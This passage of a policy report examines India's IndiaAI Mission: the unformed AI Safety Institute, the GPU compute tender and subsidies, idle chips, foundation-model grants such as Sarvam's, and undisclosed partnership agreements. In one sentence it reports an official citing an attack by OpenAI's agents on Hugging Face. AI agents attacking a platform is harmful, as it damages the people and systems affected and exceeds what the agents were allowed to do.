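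No list of chosen partners appears to be public, 17 months after the extended deadline. It is unclear whether the 13 project teams count as partners. The launch terms describe partners as taking up the pillar's projects, but the division chose the projects through separate calls, and it chose the first eight teams before the institute existed.

The institute also doesn't seem to have a head or staff of its own. IndiaAI directed questions about the partner call to a MeitY address for a fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. In March 2026, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published a breakdown of the Mission's outlay that has no line for the institute. Any money the institute receives from the Mission probably comes from the pillar's outlay or from general overheads.

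Official descriptions of the institute's status conflict. In March 2026 New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already working with universities, startups, industry and government bodies. In October Shrivastava still described it as yet to be formally constituted. An opinion article that month, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), argued that the country still lacked one. Most likely, the institute had a name, a mandate and a connection to the pillar's projects by then, but was not yet a separate organisation. It remains unclear whether it will become a company, a society or an office of MeitY.

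### What the governance guidelines add

MeitY's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 gave the institute a larger role than its resources suggest. According to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Artificial Intelligence*, an AI Governance Group coordinates policy and the AI Safety Institute does the testing. The guidelines favour a "light-touch" approach that relies on voluntary measures, so they provide no way to make a company hand over a model for testing.

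The AI Governance and Economic Group that MeitY set up in April 2026 looks like the coordinating group under a longer name, although MeitY may have intended something different. It may also lead to firmer rules. Aryan (2026) reports in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group was preparing to argue for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots.

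Regulation could eventually give the institute legal powers, but not soon. On 8 October 2026 IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It had still not appeared on 6 December, when MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

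### A cheap network or a weak institute?

There are sensible arguments for this design. Eleven of the 13 projects include a university or technical institute, which already has a laboratory and salaried faculty, so the Mission pays mainly for the extra work. Harms also differ from place to place. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute*, written before the launch, argued that a hub-and-spoke institute could bring in startups, universities and civil society, and could find harms specific to India's social and linguistic setting. The project on gender bias in farming advice addresses one such harm, which a foreign institute would be unlikely to prioritize.

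The network is cheap partly because the universities provide the computers, accept low overheads and, as institute partners, would pay half the cost. This favours institutions that are already well equipped. The hub is meant to combine the results of the small, separate grants, but it remains unfinished. Without it, India may end up with three deepfake detectors and no common way to compare them.

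The Indian institute could probably test frontier models, the most capable systems available, without its own legal standing, though critics could argue that it also needs its own money. Britain's AI Safety Institute began in 2023 inside a government department, without statutory powers, and tested models by agreement with their developers. Digital India Corporation could sign such agreements for the Indian institute. The institute could test models with downloadable weights without the developer's permission, and MeitY could make testing a condition of its support for Indian models.

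Money and staff are a more serious obstacle. The British effort started with £100 million, roughly 50 times the five-year outlay of the whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar. Testing a frontier model takes specialists and a lot of computing power, and the division has offered its stress-testing grantees none. Shrivastava cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as reasons for stronger guardrails. Yet none of the 13 project titles mentions testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or act without human control. Anvil comes closest, but it looks for security weaknesses in a model, which doesn't necessarily measure what the model could do to other systems.

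The present arrangement can support useful work on bias, privacy and deepfakes, and perhaps tests of smaller open models. Testing frontier models would require a permanent team, a computing budget and agreements with developers. The institute could get all three without waiting for Parliament to pass a law.

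## How computing providers, model developers and corporate partners are chosen

Safety grants are small compared with the Mission's support for AI developers. The startup Sarvam AI reportedly received a computing subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, nearly five times the five-year outlay of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The IndiaAI division chooses cloud companies through a tender based on price, judges written proposals from model developers, and negotiates agreements with partners such as Microsoft. Public records cover the tender most fully and contain almost nothing about the agreements.

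### The tender for computing

On 16 August 2024 the division invited cloud companies to apply for empanelment, which puts them on its list of approved suppliers but doesn't guarantee any purchases. At a meeting in September, bidders objected that the terms shut out smaller firms. MeitY then lowered the minimum turnover required and adjusted the chip specifications.

According to NeGD, the division invited 13 of the 19 bidders to present to a technical evaluation committee, which passed ten, and opened those ten bidders' price bids on 22 January 2025. The ten offered 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,461 were already installed. MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), an answer to Parliament, gives an average price of ₹115.85 an hour and an average discount of 42% from market prices.

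The L1 rate is the lowest qualifying bid for each type of chip, and other companies had to match it to supply that type. Agrawal (2025) reported in *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs* that all ten companies met the lowest bids, but for only about 14,000 chips. In a March reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), MeitY gave the exact number as 14,517. About 4,200 of the chips on offer therefore dropped out, probably because their owners wouldn't rent them at the lowest price.

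A supplier receives work only after it has obtained its chips and connected them to the division's online portal, according to Communications Today. First-round companies had until 7 August 2025 to install their chips. Shortly before the deadline, Jio Platforms and CtrlS Datacenters had installed none, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*.

The division has since held further rounds under what MeitY calls continuous empanelment. MeitY describes these rounds as open to new offers from companies already on the list, but newcomers can also join, as four companies did in the second round. By July 2025, MeitY counted 34,381 GPUs from 14 providers. In August 2026, the government told Parliament that there were 15 providers, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Two months later, Business Standard's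 *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) still gave the number as 14, perhaps because it included only the first two rounds.

### What users pay and who approves them

The providers own the chips, and the Mission pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. If the university team with the bias-testing tool needs 10,000 GPU hours (one chip running for nearly 14 months, or 64 chips for six and a half days), its bill is ₹11.59 lakh at the early average rate of ₹115.85 per hour. At the full 40%, the Mission pays ₹4.63 lakh and the team pays ₹6.95 lakh. The team could ask whether a safety grant can cover its share.

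Officials usually advertise a lower price. The Press Information Bureau's background paper *Democratising AI in India* (2026) lists more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour. veda.ng objects that ₹65 is close to the rate for entry-level chips, and that the L1 rate for Nvidia's H100, widely used to train large models, is ₹153.

The two prices are compatible if ₹65 is an average after the subsidy. In July 2025 MeitY gave ₹65 as the average subsidised rate and ₹92 as the rate for an H100, which is ₹153 less 40%. A team training a model on H100s would therefore need to budget about ₹92 an hour. MeitY (2025) also published the lowest price and the lowest bidder for each type of chip after the second round, so the team can check the unsubsidised rates.

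To apply, a user registers on the compute portal through one of the government's digital identity services and submits supporting documents. After verification, the user sends a request with a draft bill that includes the subsidy, according to IndiaAI. Universities, researchers, startups, small businesses and public bodies can apply. Startups need official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹50 lakh in annual revenue or ₹1 crore in funding, so a new company without customers or investors would probably not qualify.

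A committee called the PMEC approves the requests. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) calls it the Program Monitoring and Evaluation Committee and reports that requests for under 5,000 GPU hours get automatic approval each month, while larger ones need the committee's review. The university team's request for 10,000 hours would need review. The PMEC is not among the three governing bodies that MeitY described to Parliament, and its membership does not appear to be public.

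### Chips without users

The tender produced many chips at low prices, but it couldn't produce users. IndiaAI's letter to its providers, which is the source of the Economic Times' figures on idle chips, also shows how many the division had assigned, according to veda.ng:

| Stage | GPUs | Share of committed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by providers | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
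| In use | 7,418 | 22% |

MeitY does not appear to have published these figures itself. If they are right, 25,681 chips were idle, and the division had not assigned four-fifths of them to anyone. Users who are slow to start therefore account for only the smaller share of the idle chips. The rest are unassigned because too few teams apply, the approval process holds them back, or the available chips are not the ones they need. The division could show which by publishing the number of applications and rejections, the average wait, and the use of each type of chip.

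The Takshashila Institution partly blames the design, because the subsidy removes a financial barrier but adds administrative ones, and the portal has fixed quotas and a limited range of chips. It also gives the argument for vetting, that subsidised computing is scarce and the government has to prevent waste. That argument is weaker while most of the chips are idle, though the subsidy is still limited.

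The government reported 190 approved projects in March 2026, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). Government bodies had 78 of them, startups and small businesses 46, and researchers and universities 27, which leaves 39 unexplained. By August the total had grown to 237 projects with 93.18 lakh GPU hours. That is still little computing for the 33,099 committed GPUs, which could together supply those hours in less than 12 days.

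In October, unnamed officials told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" and described two remedies. Providers had asked to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, and they may do so. The government would also buy five years of computing time in advance in the latest tender round, which is for 10,000 more GPUs, and pass it on to users as they apply.

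Foreign sales would help providers stay profitable, but would also give them a reason to prefer customers who pay more than the L1 rate. Longer waits for Mission users could be a sign that this is happening.

The advance purchase carries a larger risk because the government would bear the cost of idle chips, which providers now bear. One official gave ₹57 and ₹168 an hour as examples of L1 rates. At those rates, running 10,000 chips around the clock for five years would cost between about ₹2,500 crore and ₹7,360 crore, while the compute pillar's entire outlay is ₹4,563.36 crore. Users would pay back up to 60% if they took all the hours, but recent use gives little reason to expect that. The government may intend to buy fewer hours, and the contract terms would show how many.

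Supply also depends heavily on Yotta Data Services, which in mid-2025 was providing about half of the GPUs (nearly 17,000 of 34,333), according to Mint's *Govt Spending on AI Makes India a Draw for Cloud Firms*. A price contest favours a company that already has a lot of hardware, so Yotta's share doesn't suggest that the tender was unfair. But a technical or financial failure at Yotta could interrupt many projects at once.

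### The call for Indian foundation models

Price matters much less in choosing who should build an Indian foundation model. In early 2025, the division invited startups, researchers and entrepreneurs to propose large or small models trained on Indian data. It received more than 500 proposals and selected 12 teams in the first two phases. By August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and eight for small language models. The applicants keep the intellectual property.

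PIB names the first 12 teams as Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI, Gan AI, Avaatar AI, BharatGen, Zenteiq, Gen Loop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra Maker's Lab. It calls them all startups, but IIT Bombay leads BharatGen and Tech Mahindra is a large IT company, so universities and established businesses can evidently be selected too.

It is much harder to tell why these teams won. Neither PIB's paper nor MeitY's answers to Parliament give the selection criteria, their weights or the reviewers' names. The division's calls for safety research, which involved far smaller sums, did include eight groups of criteria. Losing applicants have little to learn from, and outsiders can't check whether reviewers had ties to the winners. The division could help both by publishing scores and a short reason for each decision, without revealing anyone's technical plans.

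The call probably allocates more public money than the compute portal's ordinary approvals do, since by Takshashila's count most of the computing subsidy goes to Indian generative AI models. There is good reason to concentrate the money, because training a large model takes thousands of chips at once and a subsidy split evenly among 500 applicants would not have paid for even one such model. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object that India is backing selected companies without building the wider industry they need. They would judge the policy by the depth of that industry rather than the number of companies the government supports.

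### What Sarvam reportedly received

Sarvam was the first developer the government announced, in April 2025. Its terms are the best known, but they come from press reports, and no official document appears to confirm them. According to the Economic Times, which veda.ng cites through the news site MediaNama, Sarvam was to use 4,096 H100 chips for six months. The bill was ₹246.71 crore, of which the Mission would cover ₹98.68 crore, or about $11 million.

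The figures are at least consistent with each other and with the tender. The subsidy is exactly 40% of the bill. If the chips ran continuously, the price was about ₹137 per GPU hour, close to the L1 rate of about ₹140 that Business Standard reports for an H100. On the same assumption, Sarvam alone would have used about 179 lakh GPU hours, nearly twice the official total for all 237 projects. This is further evidence that the total excludes computing time for foundation models.

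Reports conflict on the subsidy rate. Outlook Business, citing the news site Moneycontrol, reported in *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* that the government would pay the full computing cost of training a foundation model and 40% of the cost for other uses. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar described a 40% discount for roughly 20 startups, which matches the reported bill. Applicants would be safer planning for 40% until the division confirms a higher rate in writing.

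Sarvam reportedly issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, debt that must later convert into shares, so the subsidy was not purely a grant. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*, also relying on the Economic Times, reported in June 2026 that the government expected to hold 1-2% of the company after a funding round that valued it at about $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the reported subsidy, possibly because the debentures convert at a lower share price than new investors paid or because Sarvam received further support. In August, veda.ng still listed the contracts and any converted stake as unverified.

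A stake lets the public share in the gains if a subsidised company succeeds. It also gives the government a financial interest in a company whose next proposal government officials will judge. No public record shows whether the other selected teams accepted the same terms, so an applicant should ask early about debentures, the conversion price and any voting rights.

In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that sells access to several AI models, including Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The launch drew heavy criticism online because Sarvam had received public money to reduce India's dependence on foreign AI. Sarvam's founders replied that the service runs on separate chips that investors paid for, and that selling access brings in money to build models, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026).

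webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) reported that MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, saw no misuse of the Mission's support by Sarvam. He argued that AI companies need revenue and confirmed that the Mission was still helping Sarvam build a trillion-parameter model. But he based his finding partly on "what Sarvam has told us" and didn't mention an audit. Usage records from the provider of the subsidised chips could show whether Sarvam used them only for training.

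IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, a register on the compute portal, already provides a partial check on concentration. It has columns for each applicant's name, chips, provider, subsidy, project length and deadline to start using the chips. The deadline suggests that the division can act against users who leave chips idle. In May 2026 the register showed a total subsidy of about ₹1,326 crore. On the reported terms, Sarvam's share would be about 7%, which is large for one company but far from a majority. A complete and current register would let anyone make the same calculation for every recipient.

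### Agreements with companies and foreign partners

In January 2025 the division and Microsoft announced a memorandum of understanding on AI training and innovation. The division's partners in the European programme for ten startups are the Paris startup campus Station F and the business school HEC Paris.

There is no public sign that the division held an open competition for either partnership. Even if startups competed fairly for places in the European programme, that would not show that other accelerators had a chance to run it.

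A competition matters less if no public money changes hands, though a company can benefit without being paid. Many memoranda only record what both sides hope to do, and neither side can enforce them. But a technology company that trains students and officials may use its own products to do so, and regular contact with the division could help it in later tenders. An accelerator also has staff and premises to pay for. No figures appear to be public for the Mission's contribution to the European programme or for any payment under the Microsoft memorandum.

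The full agreements don't appear to be public either. They would show whether the partnerships are exclusive, who pays for what, who owns any resulting data or software, and how either side can leave. A journalist or rival company could file a right-to-information request with Digital India Corporation for the agreements, the payment records and any note explaining why the division chose these partners. The corporation might withhold commercially sensitive parts, but the amount of public money and the reasons for the choice should be easier to obtain.
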